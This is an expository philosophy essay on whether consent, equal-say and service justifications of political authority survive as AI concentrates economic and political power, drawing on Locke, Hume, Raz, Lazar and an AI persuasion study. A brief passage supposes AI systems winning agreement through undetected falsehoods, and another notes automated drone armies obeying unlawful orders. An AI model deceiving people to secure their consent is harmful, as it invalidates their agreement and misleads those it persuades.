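# Whether political authority still answers to people as AI concentrates power

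## What the question asks

Political authority is the claimed right to make binding rules for people and to enforce them. Governments exercise it when they levy taxes, pass criminal laws and call up soldiers, and the people subject to it have long asked what entitles anyone to do these things. In *Legitimacy*, Bagg and Knight (2014) describe the question in its most general form as why anyone may tell anyone else what to do. European writers once answered mostly by appealing to God or natural law. In the seventeenth century, Hugo Grotius, Thomas Hobbes and Samuel Pufendorf appealed to the agreement of the people under the ruler, and their work eventually displaced the older theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). Most answers since then have been human-centred justifications, meaning arguments that authority is rightful because of what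 it does for the human beings under it or what it owes them.

Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) doubt that these justifications will survive. Rulers have needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and staff offices, which gives rulers a reason to treat them tolerably. Advanced AI might do most of that work, and the small group that controlled it could then ignore everyone else. Whether the justifications would survive this change depends on what "survive" means, which is hard to see while four ordinary words are confused with one another.

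### Power, authority, legitimacy and accountability

Power is the ability to make others do what one wants, even against their will. A man who parks across his neighbour's driveway and demands twenty dollars to move has power over her. She doesn't have to respect him, and the blocked car is the only reason he gives her to pay. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority*, power in this sense works entirely through threats and offers.

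Authority adds a claim of right. A teacher who sets homework expects her students to do it because she has set it, and to put her instruction ahead of their own plans for the evening. A tax office likewise claims that people owe the money, while the man in the driveway does not.

Legitimacy means actually having that right. Suppose two baseball teams have agreed on an umpire, and a spectator in an umpire's cap walks onto the field and starts calling strikes. Both men claim the right to decide, but only the umpire has it. If the players mistook the spectator for the umpire and obeyed him, he would have believed legitimacy, meaning that people thought he had the right. Max Weber, the German sociologist, used "legitimacy" for the belief alone. He wanted to explain why some regimes last, and he thought faith in a regime made it more stable than habit or self-interest could. His usage leaves open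 whether the regime deserves that faith.

Accountability is the ability of people under a ruler to demand reasons and to sanction or remove the ruler. The treasurer of a tennis club is accountable if she has to present the books at the annual meeting, answer the members' questions and risk losing the post. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it with the same parts: an actor must explain and justify conduct to a forum, the forum can question and judge, and the actor may face consequences. He insists on the possibility of consequences. Without it, the treasurer is not accountable, even if she answers the members' questions, publishes the accounts (transparency) or asks them how to spend the money (consultation).

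The club's rules are backed by the members' cruder power to stop paying their subscriptions. In politics, leverage is the harm that people can do to the powerful by withdrawing work, taxes, obedience or votes. It can work even if nobody recognises it as a right.

### Three ways to justify authority

There are three kinds of human-centred justification of political authority. Consent theorists hold that a government may rule people only if they have agreed to be ruled by it. The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic version in the late seventeenth century and applied the test to how a government continues to act as well as to how it was founded.

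Other philosophers think a law binds people when all of them could take part, as equals, in making it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, an early source of this idea, thought that going along silently was no substitute for taking part.

In the third family, authority is rightful when it serves people by protecting them and meeting their needs. The most influential modern version is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's service account, under which an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on the reasons they already have.

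All three appear in public documents. In the National Archives' *Declaration of Independence*, the representatives of thirteen American colonies wrote in 1776 that governments exist "to secure these rights", which is a statement about service, and derive "their just powers from the consent of the governed". They added that the people may alter or abolish a government that defeats these ends. They expressed the idea of an equal say less clearly, though they called representation in the legislature a right "formidable to tyrants only". That idea is much clearer in Article 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted on 10 December 1948. The article, as reproduced in the OSCE's *International Standards of Elections*, gives everyone the right to take part in government, directly or through freely chosen representatives. It adds that the "will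 of the people shall be the basis of the authority of government", and that the people are to express it in periodic and genuine elections, by universal and equal suffrage and a secret vote.

Neither passage bases these claims on how useful people are. The colonists appealed to rights that all men have from their creation, and Article 21 covers "everyone", including people who pay no tax and could not serve as soldiers.

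### The argument in six steps

The argument under examination combines claims from several writers. In numbered form it is this:

1. Human needs and human consent are what justify political authority.
2. Rulers respected that justification largely because they depended on people.
3. Labour-replacing AI (AI, with robots where needed, that does most paid work more cheaply than people can) removes the dependence.
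4. The wealth that AI creates moves decisions to people whom nobody authorised to make them.
5. Therefore the justification no longer restrains the powerful.
6. Therefore the justification no longer holds.

The question begins with a warning from the Al Habtoor Research Centre, a think tank. The centre says that modern political authority had to answer, however imperfectly, to "human needs and consent", and that real authority is now drifting to unelected technology billionaires. It mainly blames a belief, which it considers common among those billionaires, that humanity is a stage for some other intelligence to surpass. A separate cause is that states come to depend less on their citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for this cause. It argues that states look after their citizens largely as a by-product of needing them as workers,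 taxpayers and soldiers, and that a state living on AI profits would have little incentive to keep its citizens represented.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, makes the same point in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He writes that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the whole population, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if that leverage disappears. This is a striking admission from someone in his position, but he states the worry only briefly and leaves the detailed case to others.

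On the fourth premise, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses the phrase "power without recognized authorship" to describe private companies setting the rules for speech, visibility and access on a huge scale, outside the channels that the public recognises. Its sociological analysis concerns whether people will see such power as rightful, so it bears primarily on believed legitimacy.

How well the premises support step 5 depends heavily on the word "largely". If courts, elections, conscience and rivalry among the powerful also held rulers back, the loss of dependence would weaken the restraint without ending it. A defender of the argument can reply that those other restraints depend on people too, since a court needs officials who will carry out its rulings and an election needs soldiers who will not overturn the result. Step 5 also depends on evidence, because the third premise is a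 forecast. Amodei discusses several reasons why human work might hold out, including slow adoption by firms and tasks that need a human touch. He doubts that they will be enough, but he does not claim to have refuted them all.

### Why the last step does not follow

Step 5 describes what the powerful can get away with, while step 6 is about what they owe. To get from one to the other, the argument needs the further premise that a standard binds people only while something makes them meet it. Hardly anyone accepts that in ordinary life. A borrower still owes the money even when he could safely keep it because the lender has lost the paperwork.

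The American colonists were in something like the lender's position. By their account, the king had taxed them without their consent, dissolved their legislatures, made judges dependent on his will, and answered their petitions with "repeated injury". They had no procedure for removing him. They listed these acts as violations of consent, which would have made no sense if they had thought consent no longer mattered. They eventually enforced the requirement of consent by war, but their complaints would have been just as sound if they had lost.

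Immanuel Kant separated the standard from its enforcement more sharply. He held that a ruler may enact only laws to which all the people could have consented, and that a ruler who breaks this rule is no longer legitimate. Yet he denied that the people have any right of revolution and thought they must go on obeying. He left them only the "freedom of the pen", the liberty to say publicly what the ruler has done wrong. This position is coherent, though many readers find it hard to accept, and one coherent case of a valid standard that nobody may enforce by force is enough to show that step 6 does not follow from step 5.

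Step 6 is also somewhat self-defeating. The fourth premise, that nobody authorised the new decision-makers, is an objection only if authorisation still matters. The Al Habtoor Research Centre comes close to the same problem. It concludes that current trends "weaken the moral foundations of democratic governance", then calls on societies to insist that technology exists to serve living people, a call that would have no basis if those foundations were gone.

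Some philosophers would narrow the gap between what is right and what is in force. Hobbes thought that any ruler able to keep order deserved obedience for that reason. But he also required the ruler to protect the subjects, and a ruler does not meet that requirement merely by becoming too strong to remove. A more serious challenge comes from theorists who doubt that anyone can state standards of legitimacy apart from a society's own practices and beliefs. For David Beetham, a power relationship is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" the beliefs of the people in it. On that view, if people came to believe that being well looked after was all they could ask of a government, the standard for their society might change. Step 6 could then follow, but only if people's beliefs changed in this way, and nothing in step 5 guarantees that they would.

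A justification can thus survive in two senses. It survives as a valid standard if it still correctly states what makes authority rightful, and as an effective restraint if something still makes the powerful meet it. The first premise and step 6 concern validity, which only moral argument can settle. Step 5 and the claims about dependence and labour-replacing AI concern effectiveness, and assessing them requires history, economics and evidence about the technology. The fourth premise combines the two, because it makes a factual claim that decisions are moving and applies the standard with the words "nobody authorised". Kulveit and colleagues address only effectiveness and decline, in a footnote, to argue whether present societies are ethical or just, so a reader could accept their whole case and still reject step 6.

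Rulers can also answer to people in practice when nobody accepts their justification for ruling. If they fear riots, for example, they may keep feeding people long after everyone has stopped believing the official reasons they are in charge.

### A test case

Imagine a state that gets nearly all its revenue from taxing the profits of a few AI firms. Few residents earn wages that it could tax, and it pays all of them a comfortable income. AI systems run the hospitals, schools and public offices better than human staff did. Crime is low, and petty bribery has disappeared. The rulers publish a lot of information, survey residents often and adjust services to suit them. But the residents cannot remove the rulers. Any elections that still take place do not change who decides. A general strike would stop nothing the state needs, a tax boycott would withhold almost no revenue, and the police and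 army consist of machines that obey whoever commands them. If the rulers halved the income, residents could only object.

The pieces of this state come from existing proposals and warnings. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) describes taxes on the relevant companies as one way to finance a basic income if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour. It also warns that an automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained humans would be more likely to object to. Amodei wants such weapons to be accountable to courts and legislatures, so he is not recommending anything like the test case. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with safe streets and efficient services where citizens' votes have little effect. They also note that, as a side effect of being paid out of AI wealth, people lose their economic leverage over the state and become subject to leverage from it.

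This state appears to do well by the standard of service and badly by consent and the equal say, so anyone who judges it has to decide how much each of them counts. That makes it a more useful test than a cruel or negligent state, which would fail by all three. The surveys do not make it accountable, because they are consultation by Bovens's definition. The residents' contentment would not settle whether the state is legitimate, because it is evidence only that they believe it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a contrast that fits the case closely, between two kinds of society in which the residents could be equally comfortable. In one, the rulers have a right to rule based on a moral relationship with the citizens, who owe them obedience. In the other, the rulers have at most a justification for coercion, and they administer people's activities to bring about a good result.

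## Authority grounded in consent and an equal say

A comfortable resident of the test case could still ask what entitles the rulers to command her, and a defender of consent or of an equal say would not accept her comfort alone as an answer. Both ideas are much older than AI, and critics identified serious problems with consent long ago.

### Locke, Hume and the missing contract

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) starts from people living without government. They are naturally free and equal, so nobody has a right to command anybody else, and Locke concluded that only a person's own consent can put him under a government. Without one, each person may punish those who do harm, but people are biased judges of their own disputes, and victims are often too weak to punish offenders. People therefore agree to form a community, hand it their power to judge and punish, and accept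 the decisions of its majority.

Hardly anyone remembers agreeing to be governed. Locke replied that consent can be express or tacit. A person who swears allegiance consents expressly and becomes a permanent member of the society. A person who merely owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or travels on its roads consents tacitly and must obey its laws for as long as he does so, but he may give up his property and leave.

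Locke also limited what people can consent to. They have no right to destroy their own lives at will, so they cannot give a ruler unlimited power over those lives. Government holds its power on trust, to protect people's lives, liberties and possessions. Rulers break that trust if they seize property without the consent of the majority or its representatives, or replace the laws with their own will. The people judge whether this has happened, and if it has, they may set up another government. Some critics feared this would cause constant rebellion, but Locke replied that people put up with a great deal and revolt only after a long series of abuses.

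In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume objected that history contains almost no such agreements, since nearly every government he knew of had begun in conquest or usurpation. He also rejected the appeal to tacit consent. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages cannot realistically leave his country, so his staying does not show that he consents. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who hardly accepts the captain's authority by staying on board when he would otherwise have to jump into the sea and drown. Hume also argued, less famously, that deriving obedience from a promise explains nothing, because people ought to obey governments for the same reason they ought to keep promises, which is that society could not function otherwise.

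A. John Simmons, an American philosopher, accepted much of Hume's criticism in 1979 but kept Locke's principle that consent is what gives a government its right to rule. He pointed out that silence is sometimes consent. If the chair of a meeting proposes to meet again on Tuesday and asks for objections, the people who say nothing have agreed, because they know they have been asked, have time to speak, and can object without much trouble. Living in a country is rarely like that, since nobody has asked the residents whether they consent. Simmons concluded that almost no existing state has the consent of most of its citizens, and that almost none has a right to their obedience. Even without a duty to obey the state, people still have ordinary moral reasons not to steal or kill. Simmons later separated whether a state is worth having from whether it has a right to rule a particular person, so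 a decent state can be worth having and still lack that right.

Other philosophers have tried to keep consent as the basis of authority by asking what people would agree to under fair conditions. Kant's test of what all the people could have consented to is an early version. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, objected in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose that on Monday I would have sold you a painting for $100, not knowing its value, and that on Tuesday I find out it is worth far more. The fact that I would have agreed on Monday doesn't entitle you to make me sell it for $100 on Wednesday. What people would have accepted may be evidence that an arrangement is fair. If so, its fairness justifies it, and the hypothetical agreement adds no further justification.

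### What valid consent needs

Consent can be invalid even when someone has plainly given it. A patient's signature on a surgical form does not authorize the operation if the surgeon hid the main risk, tricked her into signing or would have operated anyway. Valid consent requires information, freedom from manipulation and a bearable way to refuse.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, concedes that people can do without a detailed account of how an AI model works if they know which rules it applied, what evidence it used and who authorised the decision. People often lack even this information. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of debt notices to people whose benefits it had calculated were too high. A class action later revealed that the system had averaged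 people's incomes in a way the government had no right to use. The recipients could not have agreed to this rule because nobody had told them about it.

The government could have published that rule, and governments could disclose much of what they keep secret about their software, so the information condition is probably the easiest of the three to repair. But AI weakens one reason rulers have to publish their rules. A legislature has to announce a law because people cannot follow a rule they have never heard of, whereas software that blocks an action works equally well if nobody knows the rule.

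### Persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for instance by deceiving her or exploiting a fear. Changing her mind with good evidence is not manipulation, so an AI system could be extremely persuasive without undermining her consent.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive current AI systems are. They released the study in June 2026 and later added a follow-up survey from September. It covers four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The researchers preregistered all four, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data. In the first three, paid volunteers rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system without being told which, and then rated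 it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a neutral topic.

The AI systems, six models from four companies, moved people about 13 points further than the neutral chat did. All the human groups did worse:

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift compared with the neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
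| Best laypeople from a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for another eight hours of training with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. Measured within each experiment, the AI's lead over the debaters was 6.0 points before this coaching and 4.1 after it. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed. Without these limits, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54.

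In the fourth experiment, volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years increased the average gift by just under 7 pence, while AI increased it by 21 pence.

None of this is manipulation in itself. In the policy experiments, the researchers told the AI to persuade by providing information, and people who hear more facts may reasonably change their minds. No one in the study agreed to a ruler or a set of terms, either. It is more worrying that the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. People's suspicion that their partner had made things up was also almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false (a correlation of 0.05). A system that stated falsehoods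 could therefore win agreement by deception, which would invalidate the consent, and the people who had agreed would probably not notice.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months. Small effects can still matter when they reach enough people. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) gives the example of an evenly divided electorate, where nudging each voter by a fraction of a per cent could change the result. But a shift on an opinion scale doesn't necessarily change a vote, and the volunteers had agreed to a long conversation, which few voters would do.

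Consent is most at risk when the party asking for it also controls the AI that does the persuading. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that companies could tilt public arguments by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to the models. They also think that cheap persuasion could help small charities and campaigners, and that accurate systems could leave people better informed. An AI company seeking the public's agreement to its own power would have an obvious reason to tilt the argument in its favor, though rival companies and critics could use persuasive systems against it.

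### Whether people can refuse

AI may harm consent most by taking away people's ability to refuse. People can disobey a law, but a digital platform can make the forbidden act impossible. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) gives the example of Meta, which put a boundary around each user's avatar in its virtual world so that no user could grope another. Few people would object to that rule, but the users did not make it and cannot break it. Lazar then describes an imaginary city, Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their time inside such systems and the designers have made every forbidden act impossible. People there can refuse only in ways the designers have provided.

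Existing systems fall well short of this, but people often have little choice about them. Employers can set office software to scan staff messages for rule violations. An employee can resign, which is bearable if she has savings and another job, but much less so if other employers have bought the same software. Courts in several American jurisdictions have used COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and a defendant cannot move his case to a court that doesn't use it.

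Such a system can be legitimate even though people cannot refuse it. People have never been able to opt out of the tax office's filing system, and a state would hardly function if each citizen could veto its computers. A citizen who had an equal part in choosing the government that adopted the system has a weaker complaint than one who had no part, so the inability to refuse is most serious where people also have no collective say.

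### Whether this is anything new

Hume's argument that almost no state ever had its people's consent does not discredit consent as a standard, because the failure of most states to meet it does not excuse the next one. The argument is right about how states acquire their subjects. The peasant who could not emigrate in 1748 was no freer to refuse his government than a benefit claimant is to refuse its software. If so, AI cannot take away consent that people never gave, but a state that uses AI can still be judged by whether it has their consent.

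The reply is weaker for everyday obedience. Governments have usually needed most people to follow the law without force, because forcing everyone takes a lot of resources. So they have had to make the law public, and people have remained able to break it. Lazar calls these "accidental virtues", moral benefits that a technology brings only because of its practical limits. He thinks people who could resist a government but do not are endorsing it at least minimally.

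Hume's sleeping passenger is a problem for that claim too. If resisting would ruin people, they do not endorse their rulers by failing to resist. But when people can march, strike or openly ignore an unpopular law at tolerable risk, their decision not to is at least weak evidence that they accept their rulers. More surveillance and quicker penalties make resistance riskier, and to that extent AI only worsens an old problem. A system that makes disobedience impossible creates a different kind of problem, because compliance is then no evidence of what anyone accepts.

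### An equal say

If it is impossible to get real consent from everyone, political authority might rest on a fair way of deciding together. Thomas Christiano, an American philosopher, starts from the claim that everyone's interests matter equally. People disagree about what equal treatment requires, and they tend to favour answers that suit people like themselves. When a small group decides for everyone, the rest have good reason to suspect it of favouring itself, even if it is trying to be fair. An equal vote and an equal chance to be heard treat people as equals in a way everyone can see, which Christiano calls public equality. He thinks this gives democratic decisions authority even over people who are sure the majority is wrong, since someone who overrides the result puts his own judgement above everyone else's. The majority loses that authority if it takes away a minority's votes or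 basic freedoms.

Niko Kolodny, another American philosopher, argues that people can object to being beneath someone else even if that person treats them kindly, just as a slave with a gentle master is still a slave. He doesn't object to every boss or surgeon, because unequal power matters less when it covers few parts of life, when people can easily leave, or when they control it together as equals. An equal vote matters because the power to make law covers a great deal and is hard to escape.

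John Rawls, probably the most influential political philosopher of the twentieth century, argued that the state may use force only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably be expected to accept as free and equal people. He proposed this test because citizens of a free society will always disagree about religion and about how to live. A ruler cannot meet it by appealing to a doctrine that only some of them believe. The test resembles hypothetical consent, and Dworkin's objection was aimed at Rawls's earlier work. But Rawls did not need an imaginary agreement to bind anyone. He could say directly that ruling people for reasons they could not be expected to share disrespects them.

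### Who authorised the AI companies

These theories concern states, but Lazar applies similar ideas to anyone who uses AI to exercise power over others. He makes three demands. The power must serve justified ends. Those who hold it must follow proper procedures, which means they must be consistent, explain their decisions and let people challenge them. They must also be the right people to hold it. Lazar calls this last requirement authority, though he acknowledges that most philosophers call it legitimacy. He thinks authority must come from the people subject to the power, through democratic procedures.

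Lazar's example is the phone apps that governments wanted for tracing the contacts of people with COVID-19. A central database would have helped human contact tracers but reduced privacy. On most phones, the apps could work properly only through a Bluetooth system that Apple and Google had designed, and the two companies chose a version that protected privacy and was no use to the tracers. Lazar thinks public health authorities in democracies should have made that choice, though he doesn't say that the companies struck the wrong balance.

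Good procedures alone do not give an institution the right to govern. Lazar thinks Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, has excellent procedures and often makes reasonable rulings. But he thinks it has no right to govern, because it exists only by the company's decision. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, makes the same complaint about Anthropic's "constitution", the principles the company uses to train its Claude models. Publishing the principles lets people criticise them, but a company that writes them alone is still asking the public to trust it with political choices that affect everyone.

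The larger choice is whether to build such systems at all. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) argue that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a choice being made by a few people at very few companies, and that this is plainly undemocratic. They define AGI as AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as the median human. Some laboratories have asked the public how their models should behave. Lazar and Pascal welcome this but observe that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because the company still decides which questions to ask. Bovens's distinction between consultation and accountability leads to the same conclusion.

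Legislatures have arguably given AI companies tacit consent by leaving them alone, but permission to build a product does not include permission to govern with it. A legislature's silence meets Simmons's conditions for consent better than an ordinary resident's does, because a legislature knows what the companies are doing and can stop them, much as governments have restricted human cloning. Yet companies can go beyond what a legislature has authorised. Digital platforms remove more material than copyright law requires to avoid liability, and Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* describes this as rewriting the law without authorisation. An AI company that a legislature has merely tolerated could do the same.

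### Customers, investors and Himmelreich

Defenders of the companies can argue that nobody needs a vote to sell a product. Steven Boykey Sidley, who rejects this argument, summarizes it in a Daily Maverick column: companies build things, customers decide whether they are worth the price, and the government occasionally bans a poison. There is a good deal of truth in this argument. Even Lazar accepts that people get too much out of digital platforms to give them up, and he does not want to abolish the power that comes with running them.

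A customer agrees only for herself. If an employer buys a program that screens job applicants, the applicants have agreed to nothing. Investors' agreement covers even less, since it entitles the directors to spend the investors' money, and shareholders usually have votes in proportion to their shares rather than one each. An essay published by Publix reports and disputes a related defence, that only the companies have the skill and speed to win a race against undemocratic rivals. At most, this is a reason for a democratic government to hire the companies.

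Lazar faces the difficult question of when a company stops selling and starts governing. He proposes that the more pervasive and important an institution is in people's lives, the stronger the case that the right to run it must come from them. This is a sliding scale with no exact threshold. A recipe app is clearly at the low end, and a system that decides what most people can read or say is at the high end. Many AI products fall in between, and reasonable people will disagree about them.

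Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls for more people to take part directly in more decisions about AI. He argues, among other things, that existing political institutions already provide democratic control, which makes new forums for participation redundant, and that participation takes time and money. People with little of either would find it hardest to take part, so hearings and assemblies could give the most influence to those who already have it.

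This is a serious objection to Abiri's proposal, which would have the public draft a constitution for AI models through citizens' assemblies and online consultations. It is much weaker against Lazar's view, which requires only that authority be traceable to the people. An elected legislature that licensed the laboratories and could withdraw the licences might satisfy both of them, but it would also give the state more power over AI. Lazar's research group, the MINT Lab, warns in its slides that centralising authority might avert the worst dangers of AI while badly damaging liberal democratic values.

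*Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* argues that outside control by democratic institutions is too limited a remedy, because AI already influences the democratic processes meant to control it. The persuasion experiments make that worry more concrete. Voters choosing a legislature to supervise AI companies might get much of their political information from those companies' models. Himmelreich's reliance on existing institutions is therefore reasonable only while those institutions remain fairly independent of the companies they supervise.

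### What each theory makes of the test case

By Locke's loose standard of tacit consent, the residents of the test case consent by living there. But he would deny that they could give rulers they cannot remove the power to halve their income at will. He mocked the idea that people would protect themselves from polecats and foxes by putting themselves at the mercy of lions. He would say that the residents keep the right to replace such a government, though the machines have left them no way to use it.

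Simmons would find that the state in the test case has no right to rule the residents who never agreed to it. He says the same of nearly every existing state, so his theory does not distinguish this one from most others. He could still say that the state is worth having for its hospitals and schools. Hume, who judged governments largely by whether they served the general interest, might have been fairly content with it.

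Hypothetical consent could support this state's authority or count against it, depending on the choice people are offered. Most people would probably accept the state and its comfortable income if the only alternative were poverty. By Dworkin's reasoning, the income would then justify the state's authority, rather than the consent, and the argument would be about service. Given a fairer choice, people who could see that their income depended on the rulers' goodwill would surely ask for some way to remove those rulers.

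The equal-say theories are less divided. Christiano would object that the residents cannot see that the rulers are treating them as equals, since the rulers alone decide what to do with the surveys. Kolodny would say that even kind rulers stand above the residents, in a relationship that covers most of life and that the residents do not control. The state roughly fits what Rawls called a "benevolent absolutism", a society that respects most human rights but denies its members a meaningful role in political decisions. He did not count such a society as well ordered. The state might satisfy Lazar's demand for justified ends, but its procedures give nobody the power to dismiss a ruler, and its rulers' authority does not come from the residents.

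If the residents had voted for the arrangement in a fair referendum, those who voted yes would have given real consent, and Simmons could accept that they had bound themselves to some extent. Locke would still say that they had tried to give away a power they never had. Lazar and Pascal expect a more gradual surrender, in which people hand one task of government after another to systems that do it better, without ever deciding to give up control. In either case, everyone born later would live under rulers they had no part in choosing and could not replace.

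## Authority grounded in service to human needs

A defender of the test case can admit that its residents never chose their rulers and cannot dismiss them, but still argue that the rulers have a right to govern because they do it well: the hospitals work, the streets are safe and everyone has enough money. Of the three human-centred justifications, AI seems to threaten service least, since it could make governments much better at meeting people's needs.

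### Hobbes on protection and self-interest

Thomas Hobbes defended a severe version of this view in *Leviathan* (1651), which he wrote during the English civil wars. He thought that people without a government would be in constant danger from one another, and that they would do well to put a single ruler above them all. In the chapters that begin with *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, he claimed that subjects owe this ruler obedience only as long as he can protect them. He also claimed that a king has selfish reasons to protect them well, because his wealth, power and honour "arise only from the riches, strength, and reputation of his subjects". In Hobbes's view, a king whose people are poor or divided cannot keep up a war against his enemies.

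No invention could make the moral claim about obedience false, but one could undermine the factual claim about the king's interests. That claim was plausible in 1651, when kings raised money from farms and trade and recruited soldiers from villages, but it assumes that a king's wealth and power come only from his subjects. A ruler with revenue from data centres and an army of machines could be rich and secure while his subjects are poor.

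Hobbes thought that people in power usually put their private interests ahead of the public's when the two conflict, because passion tends to be stronger than reason. This was part of his case for monarchy, since he thought a king's interests were the same as the public's, while a corrupt member of an assembly might gain more from treachery than from his country's prosperity. If AI separates the king's interests from the public's, he too might gain more from betraying the public, and Hobbes's reasoning suggests he usually would. Even in Hobbes's time, the shared interest protected people only as a group, and he conceded that a king could take everything a subject owned to enrich a favourite.

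AI could remove Hobbes's grounds for expecting good government without removing the duty to obey. That duty might even be easier to establish, because a ruler with drones and constant surveillance could protect people better than any king did. Hobbes thought people naturally obey whoever protects them, so a company that kept order after a state collapsed could acquire their obedience on the same terms.

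In *Leviathan*, Hobbes gives the ruler the broad task of securing the people's safety, which includes "all other contentments of life" that they can gain by lawful work. But the ruler answers for this task to God alone, so the people can be entitled to good service and still have nobody to complain to if they don't get it.

### Raz's service account

In Joseph Raz's version, a ruler must do more than protect people. His central claim, the normal justification thesis, is that an authority is legitimate over a person if she would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by trying to follow its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. These reasons include what is good for her and what she owes to others. *The Service Conception* (Kirby, 2017) explains that Raz treats them as facts, which hold whether or not she believes in them. An authority must also base its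 directives on these reasons. A minister who bans a medicine to help his brother sell a rival product fails this requirement, even if the ban happens to be wise.

Raz also thought that an authority's directive "should replace some of" the reasons that bear on what a person should do, as Himma quotes him in *Just cause you're smarter than me*. Suppose two neighbours ask an arbitrator to settle where their fence should go. If each treats the ruling as one more reason to weigh against the old ones, the arbitrator has settled nothing. The neighbours may still think the arbitrator got it wrong, but they should not act on that opinion.

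The account has an exception, which Kirby calls the independence condition. In some matters, it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide correctly. A woman who let an agency choose her husband might find a more suitable man, but she would lose a large part of what makes a marriage her own. An authority has no legitimate power over choices like this, however good its judgement.

### Seventy, eighty and ninety-five

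Suppose that the same woman faces a hundred yes-or-no questions about matters that affect other people, such as whether her old car is safe to drive and whether she should stay at home with a fever. On her own, she answers 70 of them correctly. A human agency would get 80 right and an AI-run agency 95. If her mistakes are unrelated to theirs, the numbers work out like this:

| Whom she follows | Right answers in 100 | Times she privately disagrees | Disagreements in which she is right |
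|---|---|---|---|
| Herself | 70 | none | none |
| Human agency | 80 | 38 | 14 |
| AI-run agency | 95 | 32 | 3 or 4 |

If she overruled the AI-run agency whenever she disagreed with it, she would be back at 70. If she overruled it in a random half of those cases, she would get between 82 and 83 right. This loss of accuracy is why Raz wanted directives to replace her reasons, and it grows as the agency gets better.

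Both agencies strictly pass the normal justification thesis, which compares each with her own judgement. But Kirby summarises the account's purpose as justifying authority only when it is the best means of acting on the reasons a person has. The AI-run agency better meets that standard, because she would make 15 more mistakes by following the human one.

Raz thought a government's authority could vary by person and by subject. An expert pharmacologist, for example, might not be bound by the government's views on drug safety, because she knows more about it than the government does. On this view, every citizen who outperforms the state at something is exempt from its authority on that subject. AI that outperformed everyone at nearly everything would remove most of these exemptions.

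The justification from needs still applies in this example, since the AI-run agency has authority precisely because it serves people. But it no longer limits who rules, because the agency would have the same authority whoever owned it or appointed its managers, and whether or not anyone could dismiss them. The independence condition limits which subjects the agency may decide, and it would limit an elected parliament in the same way. One could extend the condition to politics and claim that a community should make its own laws even when it makes worse ones. That position is respectable, but its main idea comes from the argument for an equal say.

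### Whether the expert is the boss

David Estlund, an American philosopher, grants in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that some people know better than others, but he denies that this entitles them to rule. In Cato Unbound's *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), he argued with the economist Bryan Caplan about whether people who understand economics should have more political power. Even if Catholics were right about what the law should be, Estlund says, they would not be entitled to rule everyone else. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks, and he sees no reason to treat economists differently.

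Raz's answer to Estlund's question is that the AI-run agency is the boss because the woman will more often do what she ought to do if she obeys it. Whether or not this is a good answer, it supplies the premise that Estlund says is missing. To defeat it, Estlund must also require that a claim to expertise be acceptable to all reasonable people, including those who are mistaken. He argues that experts as a group may share some bias that nobody has yet thought to check for, even after researchers control for race, class, gender and religion. A reasonable citizen could have the same doubt about the AI-run agency's score of 95, because somebody chose the questions and wrote the answer key.

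Caplan objected to this requirement in Cato Unbound (2006), arguing that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. Thomas Mulligan argues that the same objections would defeat democracy along with every other plausible form of government. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, accepts that expertise does not necessarily justify greater authority but argues that Estlund's reasoning does not rule out every kind of expert government. These are strong replies, particularly Mulligan's, because reasonable people disagree about voting rules too. Estlund's point is safest where people dispute what the right answers are. Many reasonable people would reject a score for getting abortion law right, for example, though few would reject a good record of predicting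 which bridges will collapse.

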